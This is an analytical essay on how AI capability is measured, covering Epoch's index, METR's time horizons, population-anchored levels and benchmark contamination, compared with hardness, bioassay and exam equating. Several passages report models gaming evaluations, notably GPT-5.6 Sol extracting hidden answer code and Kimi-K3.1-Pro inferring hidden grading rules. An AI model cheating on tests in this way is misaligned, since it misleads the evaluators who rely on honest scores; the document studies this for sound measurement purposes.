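Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may then have no informative test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index links them through models and benchmarks from the years between. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams.

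Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that relates a model to a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. In Epoch's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. In raw percentages, the same improvement would look more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

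Epoch estimates every *C*, *D* and α together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about capability. Each model's result is a mean with a 90% interval.

The formula does not determine the size of a point or the position of zero. Adding 50 to every *C* and *D*, or doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every α, leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch therefore fits the formula on a raw scale, then stretches and shifts the scale so that two AI models have chosen values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in June 2024, is set at 130, and GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, is set at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between these two models, as a degree Celsius was once a hundredth of the gap between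 the freezing and boiling points of water.

The two anchors have no uncertainty by definition, like the mass of the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram. Epoch AI lists them at 130.00 and 150.00 with no interval. GPT-5.1 scores 149.63, close to the upper anchor, and has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5 scores 162.48 and has an interval 6.4 points wide. Any uncertainty in the true distance between the anchors carries over to the other models' scores, and it probably affects models far from both anchors more.

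Revised data can therefore change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Suppose that GPT-5 is 2.0 raw units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a newer model is 1.1 units above GPT-5. The newer model then has an index of 150 + 20 × 1.1/2.0, or 161. If new benchmark results reduce the estimated gap between the anchors to 1.8 and change nothing else, the newer model's index rises to 162.2. Epoch AI acknowledges that values may shift slightly in this way and that it may revisit the anchors. If a company withdraws an old model, nobody can test it on new benchmarks, and its position on the scale then depends on its existing results.

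Two indexes can use the same formula but have different units. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, Anthropic has its own version of the index, which adds many internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because too few results link the internal data to the public data.

Epoch describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On any one benchmark, a ten-point rise multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever it starts, about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. This is a reason to treat the index as an interval scale, but the steps are equal because of the logistic formula. Choosing another S-shaped curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others while keeping the models in the same order.

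The index also assumes that one underlying ability explains the scores. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very capable in its own field. If a model has a value of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, the overall value understates its mathematical ability and overstates its ability in some other area. Ratios of index values have no meaning, so a value 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's does not make GPT-5 15% more capable.

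### METR's time horizon

An index value such as 150 has no meaning outside the index, whereas METR's time horizon uses familiar units of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model can complete half of the time. A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that typically take people two hours, and the model may finish them sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

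A laboratory can trace an hour to the SI second with an ordinary clock, just as NIST can trace the depth of a Rockwell indentation to the metre. In both cases, most of the measurement's definition comes from a procedure rather than from the traceable unit. METR's procedure uses a set of tasks, a group of people and a curve.

The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the results. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. When it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The professionals know less about a task than an employee would know about similar work, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would take on the job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the group an "exceedingly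 small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers.

METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The formula, which METR (2026) sets out in an analysis of its modelling choices, can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If *h* is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has a success rate of 50% on 2-hour tasks, 80% on 30-minute tasks and 20% on 8-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. A smaller β makes the curve flatter and moves the two horizons further apart.

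This construction supports ratios better than an index does. If every person had worked at half the speed, every horizon would double, but the ratio between two models and the time it takes the best horizon to double would stay the same. A sample of people who are faster or slower than usual by the same factor on every task therefore does not distort METR's trend, which answers part of Transformer's criticism. However, errors that grow with task length could distort it. According to METR's analysis, 80% of single timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. With data this noisy, the recorded lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the most capable models.

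The unit also requires that tasks that take people longer be harder for AI models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a field from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the human time raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. The formula would still produce a horizon in hours for such a field, but that horizon would have little to do with the models' success.

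### What moved METR's numbers

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite. It went from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53, and it also changed the software that runs the tests. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models, including these three:

| Model | Horizon with old suite | Horizon with new suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
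| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min |

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one, a small change relative to the 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The ratios between models changed more. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new suite better and worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated", but the change was not slight across several generations of models. METR has measured human times for only five of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

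METR attributes a relatively small share of these changes to the new software. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is chance, but o3 and one other model solved significantly more tasks with the old software, so the change of software had some effect.

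In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve slightly too flat. If a strong model succeeds at 80% of 2-hour tasks, its curve falls to 50% at 8 hours when the slope β is 1, but at 9.3 hours when β is 0.9. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, although no model had attempted any task again.

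A model's time horizon can fall when its performance improves. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally fails very short tasks, and these failures flatten its curve. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the horizon fell to 9 hours. METR (2026) describes a similar effect, in which a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very long tasks. A measure of capability should at least never fall when performance improves. The percentage of tasks solved meets this condition, but the time horizon does not always meet it, so small differences between two horizons are weak evidence even of which model is more capable.

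Using other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Excluding the few public tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Most of these alternatives give estimates within the published intervals. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

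The widest range comes from different ways of counting cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives a horizon of more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

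More data would not settle which figure is right, because each rule defines a different quantity. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it gives no credit for a task that the model could have solved honestly. Counting it as success combines skill at the task with skill at finding flaws in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR regards none of the figures as robust, partly because the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours.

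METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Epoch's table supports this, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.06 and Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier, at 162.48. The agreement is reassuring, but a model that cheats on METR's tasks may also cheat on some of the benchmarks in Epoch's index.

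### Levels anchored to the world population

METR's human reference is a group of professionals. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using everyone alive. They argue that claims of "human-level" AI often rest on whichever people were easiest to recruit, such as graduate students, and that a model can seem above or below human level depending on who took the test. Their scales would give each problem a level

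*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would solve it under exam conditions and *B* is a chosen base. If *B* is 10, a problem that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. A model that could solve level 3 reasoning problems would have an ability that about one person in a thousand has. The researchers use separate scales for 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge.

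The researchers combined public data from five sources: the international school tests PISA and TIMSS; ICAR, a set of open reasoning puzzles; a 13-question reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study; and ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions built for language models, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot. A language model rated how much of each ability a question demands, using a written scale from 0 to 5. Language models also received each question's success rate and a description of the people who took the test, and used these to estimate the success rate for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language.

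Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers could not check these estimates directly. Instead, they tested whether a language model could infer the success rate of all of a test's participants from the rate of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. This worked well on ICAR, where the model's estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the unadjusted subgroup rates. On TIMSS the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the model's estimates correlated less strongly with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup rates did (about 0.83).

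On TIMSS, the adjusted numbers were worse by that measure than the unadjusted ones. This is a serious weakness, because TIMSS covers many countries and so is closer than ICAR to the problem of estimating a rate for the whole world. Romero and colleagues expect better models and data to close the gap. They also report that errors increase with cultural distance, and adults who never went to school are further from the participants in a school test than any subgroup they could check.

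They then compared the written demand levels with the estimated success rates to find the base for each ability. The base is about 32 for volume, roughly the amount of material in a task, and about 5.1 for knowledge. About one person in 33,000 can therefore solve a problem three levels up on the volume scale, and about one in 130 can on the knowledge scale. For comprehension and spatial reasoning the base is close to 1, which means questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. A logarithm cannot have base 1, so those two scales need new questions before they can have a unit. For reasoning about other people's minds, the questions with higher ratings were even easier than those with lower ratings, probably because there were too few of them.

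Romero and colleagues claim a ratio scale, and the formula for *L* supports this in a limited sense. A problem that everyone solves is at level 0, and changing the base multiplies every level by the same number. Level 4 is twice level 2 because one in 10,000 is the square of one in 100. This ratio compares degrees of rarity and does not mean that a level 4 problem is twice as hard. The formula they use to find the bases also adds half a level, left over from an earlier version of the scales. This puts a problem that everyone solves at 0.5 instead of 0, which preserves the differences between levels but makes the ratios wrong.

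Romero and colleagues compare their approach with horsepower, the unit James Watt used to express an engine's power in terms of a horse's. Horsepower can describe a mill or a light bulb, although neither involves a horse. The comparison works for the size of the unit, since a familiar reference can be arbitrary and still be useful. But engineers can measure power without horses, as force times speed, and one horsepower is now about 746 watts, so a light bulb's rating would not change if horses became stronger. A problem's level, by contrast, depends only on people's success at solving it. If schools improved, every problem they taught would drop to a lower level, and so would any AI model that had learned to solve it. Romero and colleagues could prevent this by fixing the levels to the population of one year, but that year's estimates, including any errors, would then define the scale.

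## Whether AI measurement resembles these fields more than physics

Capability scores lack the kind of equation that lets engineers rate a light bulb in horsepower, which suggests an argument for treating AI evaluation as a relative of vaccine potency, blood tests and hardness:

1. No accepted theory derives what an AI model can do from SI quantities.
2. Every capability score depends on a procedure or on a reference set of tasks, people or models.
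3. Other fields in that position have made their results comparable by agreeing on references.
4. AI evaluation could therefore do the same.

Even if AI measurement resembles these fields more than physics, agreed references may not work for it, because AI models may not meet the conditions under which they worked in those fields.

Published work already makes parts of this comparison. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) treats the evaluation of medical AI as calibration, with reference cases as the standards, repeated evaluation as recalibration, and monitoring in use as a search for drift. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes that scientists check an AI system's judgment as a laboratory checks an instrument, with a known sample and a verified control. In both works the AI system is the measuring instrument, since it judges patients or experiments. In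 a capability test, the model is the object being measured, like the steel bar in a hardness test, and the benchmark is the instrument, like the hardness machine. Extending the comparison to International Units and hardness scales is an inference from the history of those fields.

### Compute and formal theory as possible foundations

The most likely physical foundation for AI measurement is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers can count operations, and the SI treats counts as quantities with the unit one. Compute also predicts the finished model's error in guessing the next word of a text. Under the neural scaling laws, which Kearns (2026) explains in the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, this error falls as a power of the compute when developers increase the model's size, training data and compute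 in the right proportions. If the power is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%.

No equation derives a model's skill at mathematics or software repair from its skill at predicting text, though its size still predicts much of its performance. According to Kearns, when researchers extract a general ability from benchmark scores, as psychologists extract intelligence from test results, the ability they find is often a stand-in for model size. Kearns's statistical model treats size and capability as distinct, with size influencing a few capabilities and those capabilities influencing the scores, with some measurement error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores, it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a scaling-law model whose main input had turned out to be another stand-in for size. This is some evidence that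 size does not capture everything benchmarks measure.

Compute relates to an AI model's capability roughly as mass relates to a hormone's activity. Chemists could replace insulin units with milligrams because equal masses of pure insulin have equal effects. Equal compute produces equal capability only if developers also use similar data and methods, but developers compete by using different ones.

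*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) divides an AI system into layers. Engineers can trace the voltage and energy use of the hardware to the SI with ordinary instruments. Task success and traits such as cooperation belong to higher layers, where Perrier expects measurement to have more in common with psychology. A buyer can therefore compare the energy use of two models in joules, but this doesn't measure their capabilities.

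Perrier also proposes a formal theory of measurement. Researchers would start from a relation such as "model A is at least as capable as model B" and work out whether any set of numbers preserves it. Sometimes none does. For example, if three models take three tests and "more capable" means better on most of them, A can be more capable than B, B more capable than C, and C more capable than A, and no set of numbers can preserve that cycle.

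| Test | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No assignment of one score to each model can reproduce this pattern, so the relation lacks even an ordinal scale. Perrier counts such cases among the obstacles and accepts that a single scale of capability might not exist. A formal theory could establish which type of scale a score belongs on, but it would not connect the score to the SI's defining constants.

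The lack of a theory could be temporary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, suggests that people may be waiting for a theory that does for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. But even before thermodynamics, different thermometers roughly agreed on what was hotter and by how much. People still disagree about what they mean by capability, and better physics would not resolve that disagreement.

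### Dependence on procedures and references

The premise that every capability score depends on a procedure or a reference set is easier to defend. Kearns cites several studies in which models' scores changed drastically when researchers paraphrased questions or changed only the names in arithmetic problems. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that scientists from 11 countries discussed that April, notes that evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple experimental design choices. The size of the unit can also be changed. According to the forum post, the Epoch Capabilities Index first gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7, which became 150 when Epoch changed the scale.

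A physicist might answer that SI units rest on agreement too. Romero and colleagues make this point about the metre, which its inventors based on the size of the Earth because they needed some reference. But a disagreement between two kilogram experiments reveals an error, whereas two benchmarks can disagree about which model is better at mathematics and both results may be correct for the problems each benchmark contains.

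Agreed references made results from different thyroid-stimulating hormone assays agree more closely, and did the same for clotting tests, but they helped less with factor VIII products and SARS-CoV-2 antibody tests. An agreed reference helps when the things people measure behave like the reference, and there are four reasons to doubt that AI models do.

### Leaked test items and training for the test

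A hormone stays the same whether or not a laboratory plans to test it, but a language model's training data may include the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways a score can lose its meaning. In benchleaking, the test's questions and answers enter the training data. In benchmaxxing, developers optimise for the test without using its items, for example by training on similar problems.

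The researchers looked for leaked test problems in four public base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet tuned for users. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test problem as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer when neither was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and then wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling "examble".

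Marking every leaked problem wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. Much of this reversal comes from the marking rule, because a model that reproduces 96% of a test can score at most 4% under it, regardless of ability. Comparing the problems ERNIE reproduced with those it did not is more informative. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

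| Benchmark | Share leaked | Reported score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Success on leaked items | Success on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the problems it did not reproduce. Either it could have solved most of these tests without the leak, or the strict matching rule missed much of what had leaked. ERNIE's scores therefore cannot serve as a measure of its skill, but the study does not show that it is the weakest of the four.

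In a second experiment, the researchers ran two AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, on 89 programming tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. The pass rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder for anyone, which could explain some of the drop. Kimi's pass rate was 1.11 times DeepSeek's on the original tasks and 1.09 times on the altered ones, so the comparison between the models changed little. In a bioassay, the comparison likewise holds when a disturbance affects the standard and the sample equally. Comparisons of HumanEval scores lack this protection, because ERNIE reproduced 96% of the benchmark and DeepSeek's base model only 9%.

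Kimi-K3.1-Pro also wrote down grading rules that its instructions did not contain. An automatic judge found such rules in 9 of 63 tasks while the model was working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. In one task, which asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check. Music textbooks give conventional ranges, so judging from this example alone, the model may have guessed them. Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence in an earlier audit, which the paper summarises. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept applying the old rule.

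Testers cannot rely on catching every leak. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found no detection method that works consistently across types of leak, levels of access to the model and stages of training. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests that hard questions by specialists are less likely to leak, so the hardest items in a contaminated benchmark still give useful information. ERNIE's results fit this only partly, since it reproduced 34.6% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but none of two sets of common-sense questions.

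Developers can also raise a score by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, the voting site, before releasing Llama 4, and that a few companies could withdraw scores they did not like. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best rating will be about 20 points too high on average, with no leak and no improvement in any model.

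Although hormones do not change in response to tests, the people who sell biological products adapt to the tests. In 2008 investigators traced severe and sometimes fatal reactions in patients to heparin that suppliers had adulterated with a cheap, chemically modified sugar chain. The substitute also slowed clotting, so the batches had passed the potency test then in use. Pharmacopoeias changed their tests to detect it. Hardness technicians adjusted machines to match the test blocks, and the United States Pharmacopeia warns that selectively repeating assays biases the average. Biological measurement remained useful despite gaming because testers added tests that respond to different properties and restricted which results count. AI testers can similarly use altered or unpublished tasks and require companies to disclose every attempt.

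That reply answers the charge that gaming is unique to AI, but the references still work differently. WHO wants as many laboratories as possible to use ampoules from the same batch, and wide use makes the unit more useful, whereas publishing a benchmark makes its questions more likely to enter training data. A benchmark therefore works best if few people see it, which also makes it harder for others to check.

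### Models that differ in kind

Relative potency has a single value only if the sample behaves like a dilution of the standard. AI models are trained on different data with different methods, so they may be more like different drugs than stronger and weaker solutions of one drug.

METR's time horizons illustrate the difficulty, although the link to bioassays is an inference. The curves behind them can differ in steepness, and model B has the flatter curve in the invented example below.

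| Model | Steepness (β) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| B | 0.6 | 4 hours | 24 minutes |

Model B's time horizon is twice model A's at a 50% success rate, but only 0.8 times A's at 80%. Neither ratio is the true one, as with dose-response lines that cross in a bioassay. Occasional failures on very short tasks flattened Claude Opus 4.6's curve of success rate against task length, which can produce this kind of crossing.

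Benchmarks also provide evidence that models have different profiles. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive, so a model that was high on it tended to do well on everything. The second was high for models that were good at using a computer to complete tasks and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest, which included GPT-5, all came from OpenAI. The second component was only of borderline statistical significance, but it fits Anthropic's public emphasis on programming agents.

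A bioassay laboratory tests every sample for parallelism and reports no potency when the test fails. AI testers could similarly check whether the ratio between two models' scores is stable across difficulty levels before they publish it. If it isn't, they could report time horizons at two success rates or separate scores for each field, which would leave fewer single-number comparisons.

### Several abilities in one index

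If models have different strengths, an index that averages over many benchmarks mixes several abilities. A single number can still summarise the scores fairly well, because models tend to rank similarly across benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

The correlations between benchmarks may exaggerate how well the index compares models of the same age. Among children from 6 to 16, height and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds they are nearly unrelated. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks spanning many years will correlate more strongly, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model than for ranking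 two rivals released in the same month, which is how buyers and journalists often use it.

Some of the agreement in Epoch's analysis may also come from how Epoch handled missing scores. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch filled the gaps with values based on the five most similar models. That can make the scores look more regular than a complete set would.

Epoch describes two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs success on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Scores look much the same in both cases until a developer stops investing in one ability. Epoch treats the Claude-like component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, and developers' heavy spending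 on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

The International Unit for heparin works for a mixture because manufacturers make heparin in similar ways and its composition changes little from batch to batch. If the contingent explanation is right, an index of AI capability is the same kind of unit, and it remains useful while developers pursue roughly the same mixture of abilities. It would be misleading for a model trained mainly for mathematics, just as the heparin unit would be for an extract with a very different range of chain lengths. The comparison with heparin is an inference, but it is consistent with Epoch's warning about specialised models.

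### A range of ability that keeps moving

If a new hormone batch is a thousand times as strong as the standard, the laboratory dilutes it a thousandfold and measures it as usual. Testers can't dilute an AI model in the same way, because when they limit its working time or the length of its answers, they don't know what fraction of its capability remains. Once a benchmark has saturated, it shows only that the best models can answer its hardest questions.

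Rockwell testing handles a similar problem by using separate scales for hard and soft metals, with empirical tables to convert between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index likewise links old benchmarks to harder new ones, though Epoch AI calls its work "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together".

The forum post doubts that the links support the conclusions a forecaster wants to draw from them. Benchmark designers choose questions that separate the current models, so the reference changes along with the models. If progress slows while each new benchmark covers a narrower range of difficulty than the last, scores on the newest benchmark will still rise quickly, and progress may look steady. Epoch's statistical model can distinguish this case from steady progress only because it assumes that the response curves for all benchmarks have the same S shape. Under that assumption, a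 rise from 27% to 50% represents the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%, on every benchmark.

The post also shows how much the choice of scale affects the apparent speed of progress, even though the order of the models stays the same. METR's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, which is closer to how the index behaves, the same step is a little over one doubling and continues a nearly straight line.

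Romero and colleagues prefer a human reference population to a population of models, which they consider too volatile. Human ability changes slowly, so a human reference does not have to be replaced every year. However, it cannot rank problems that nobody can solve, because their formula gives all of them an infinite level. METR's time horizons have the same limit, since a task needs a human completion time before it can be used to estimate a horizon.

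The best available response is for AI testers to run several recent models on both the old benchmark and the new one, much as WHO does with a standard and its replacement. Each replacement adds a link to a chain, and errors accumulate from link to link, as they do for an International Unit. A standard in freeze-dried ampoules can last for decades, but a benchmark often lasts two years, so a chain of five links might cover most of a century for a hormone and a decade for AI. Comparisons over one or two links can be sound, but a claim about how many times more capable a 2026 model is than a 2019 model depends on the whole chain and on the assumed curve.

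### The comparison with educational and psychological testing

Schools and psychologists have measured abilities for longer than AI companies have, and many researchers regard their work as the natural model for measuring AI. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that capability resembles democracy or ideology, which social scientists have measured for decades despite disagreeing about what they are. Their framework has four levels: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements.

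In their view, AI researchers often go from a broad concept to an instrument without defining the concept. For example, among benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, MATH refers to "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A model could improve at one and not the other. Metrologists would say that the measurand is unsettled, and a shared reference cannot fix that.

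Wallach and colleagues recommend several kinds of evidence for checking an instrument's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Its scores should agree with those of other tests of the same concept, should not vary with unrelated things, and should predict results outside the test. As an example of failure, they mention mathematics benchmark scores that were correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data.

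The validity of a score also depends on the claim it is used to support. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI policy and research, gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result supports the claim that the model can solve such problems, but claiming that it reasons like an expert mathematician requires evidence about common sense, adaptability and much else. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences and proposed a checklist for establishing construct validity.

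Testing organisations also have a method for replacing questions, called equating. An exam board writes a new version of its exam each year, so that last year's questions are no use to cheats, and the versions differ slightly in difficulty. The board gives both versions to comparable groups, or includes some common questions, and then converts scores. In the simplest method, a score *x* on version X corresponds to

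*y* = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(*x* − μ_X)

on version Y, where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. If version X has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and version Y has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 12, a 70 on X corresponds to a 67 on Y.

For leaked questions, exams are therefore a better model for AI than hormones. Students prepare for tests, some obtain the questions in advance, and exam boards expect this. Equating lets the boards discard a reference as soon as many people have seen it and still keep the scale. Equating has a condition similar to commutability, since the conversion must be the same for different groups of students, though that parallel is also an inference. A conversion derived from models that had not seen leaked questions would be wrong for ERNIE.

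Educational testing fits AI less well in its reliance on a population. Test designers try out questions on large samples of people, who are all members of one species and mostly went to school. AI testers have far fewer models, many of them from the same companies. Tests designed for people may also measure something else in a model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains the requirement of measurement invariance. In a common statistical model, a person's answer to item *i* is

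*x*ᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢ ξ + error

where ξ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the item responds to it, and τᵢ is the starting level. Two populations are comparable if the items have the same τ and λ in both. The paper shows a personality test failing this requirement between people and language models.

The requirement is close to parallelism, because both require the two things being compared to share one response curve. Parallelism is easier to check in a bioassay, since the laboratory chooses the dose, whereas nobody can observe ξ directly. Other research also casts doubt on using human questionnaires to measure language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites studies in which one model gave nearly opposite personality profiles when researchers reworded the questions, and answers moved up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the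 socially desirable end as a questionnaire went on. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that tests of sexism, racism and morality were poor predictors of models' behaviour in realistic tasks.

These failures concern how models describe themselves, which is different from how well they solve problems. Romero and colleagues answer the general worry with evidence that people and AI models tend to fail on the same questions when researchers measure difficulty well. On simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, models' success fell along the usual S-shaped curve as difficulty increased. Wallach and colleagues reject the naive use of human tests but want researchers to adopt the process social scientists use to build and check such tests.

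Educational testing is the closer comparison for most capability scores. It has methods for defining an ability, replacing exposed questions and testing whether a score means the same thing for two groups. Biological standardisation adds practices for keeping results comparable between laboratories, such as storing a reference with a named custodian, running different methods on the same material, and not reporting a number when parallelism fails.

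### Which premises stand, and for which scores

The premise that no theory derives capability from SI quantities holds for every score considered here, including METR's time horizon, which is in hours but would change with a different set of tasks. It does not apply to compute, energy use or running time, which are ordinary physical or counted quantities. Every score also depends on a procedure or reference set. Experience in other fields supports the remaining premise only for things that respond to a test as the reference does, and how well AI models meet that condition depends on the kind of score.

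| Score | Closest relative | Main threat to the resemblance | Whether agreed references could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | Rockwell hardness | Leaked questions | Yes, with unpublished questions and one stated harness |
| Rating from pairwise votes | Taste panels and chess ratings | Selective publication, changing voters | Partly, if the site records every submission |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The heparin unit, or a general exam | Specialised models, a moving range | Yes for models of similar profile and date, less for long spans |
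| METR time horizon | Hardness, in a familiar unit | Curves of different steepness, too few long tasks | Yes within the range of tasks that people have timed |
| Levels anchored to the world population | Educational tests | No human results at the top, untested estimates | Yes for abilities within the human range, once someone tests a broad sample |

The entries in this table are judgments by analogy, and better evidence could change them. The entry for percentages is the most secure, because hardness numbers have no meaning outside their test procedures and can still settle disputes between buyers and sellers. Government testers have also begun with procedures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers its purpose and scope and then begins its practical advice with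 how to define an evaluation's objective and select tests for it.

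## How much rigor conventional units allow in AI evaluation

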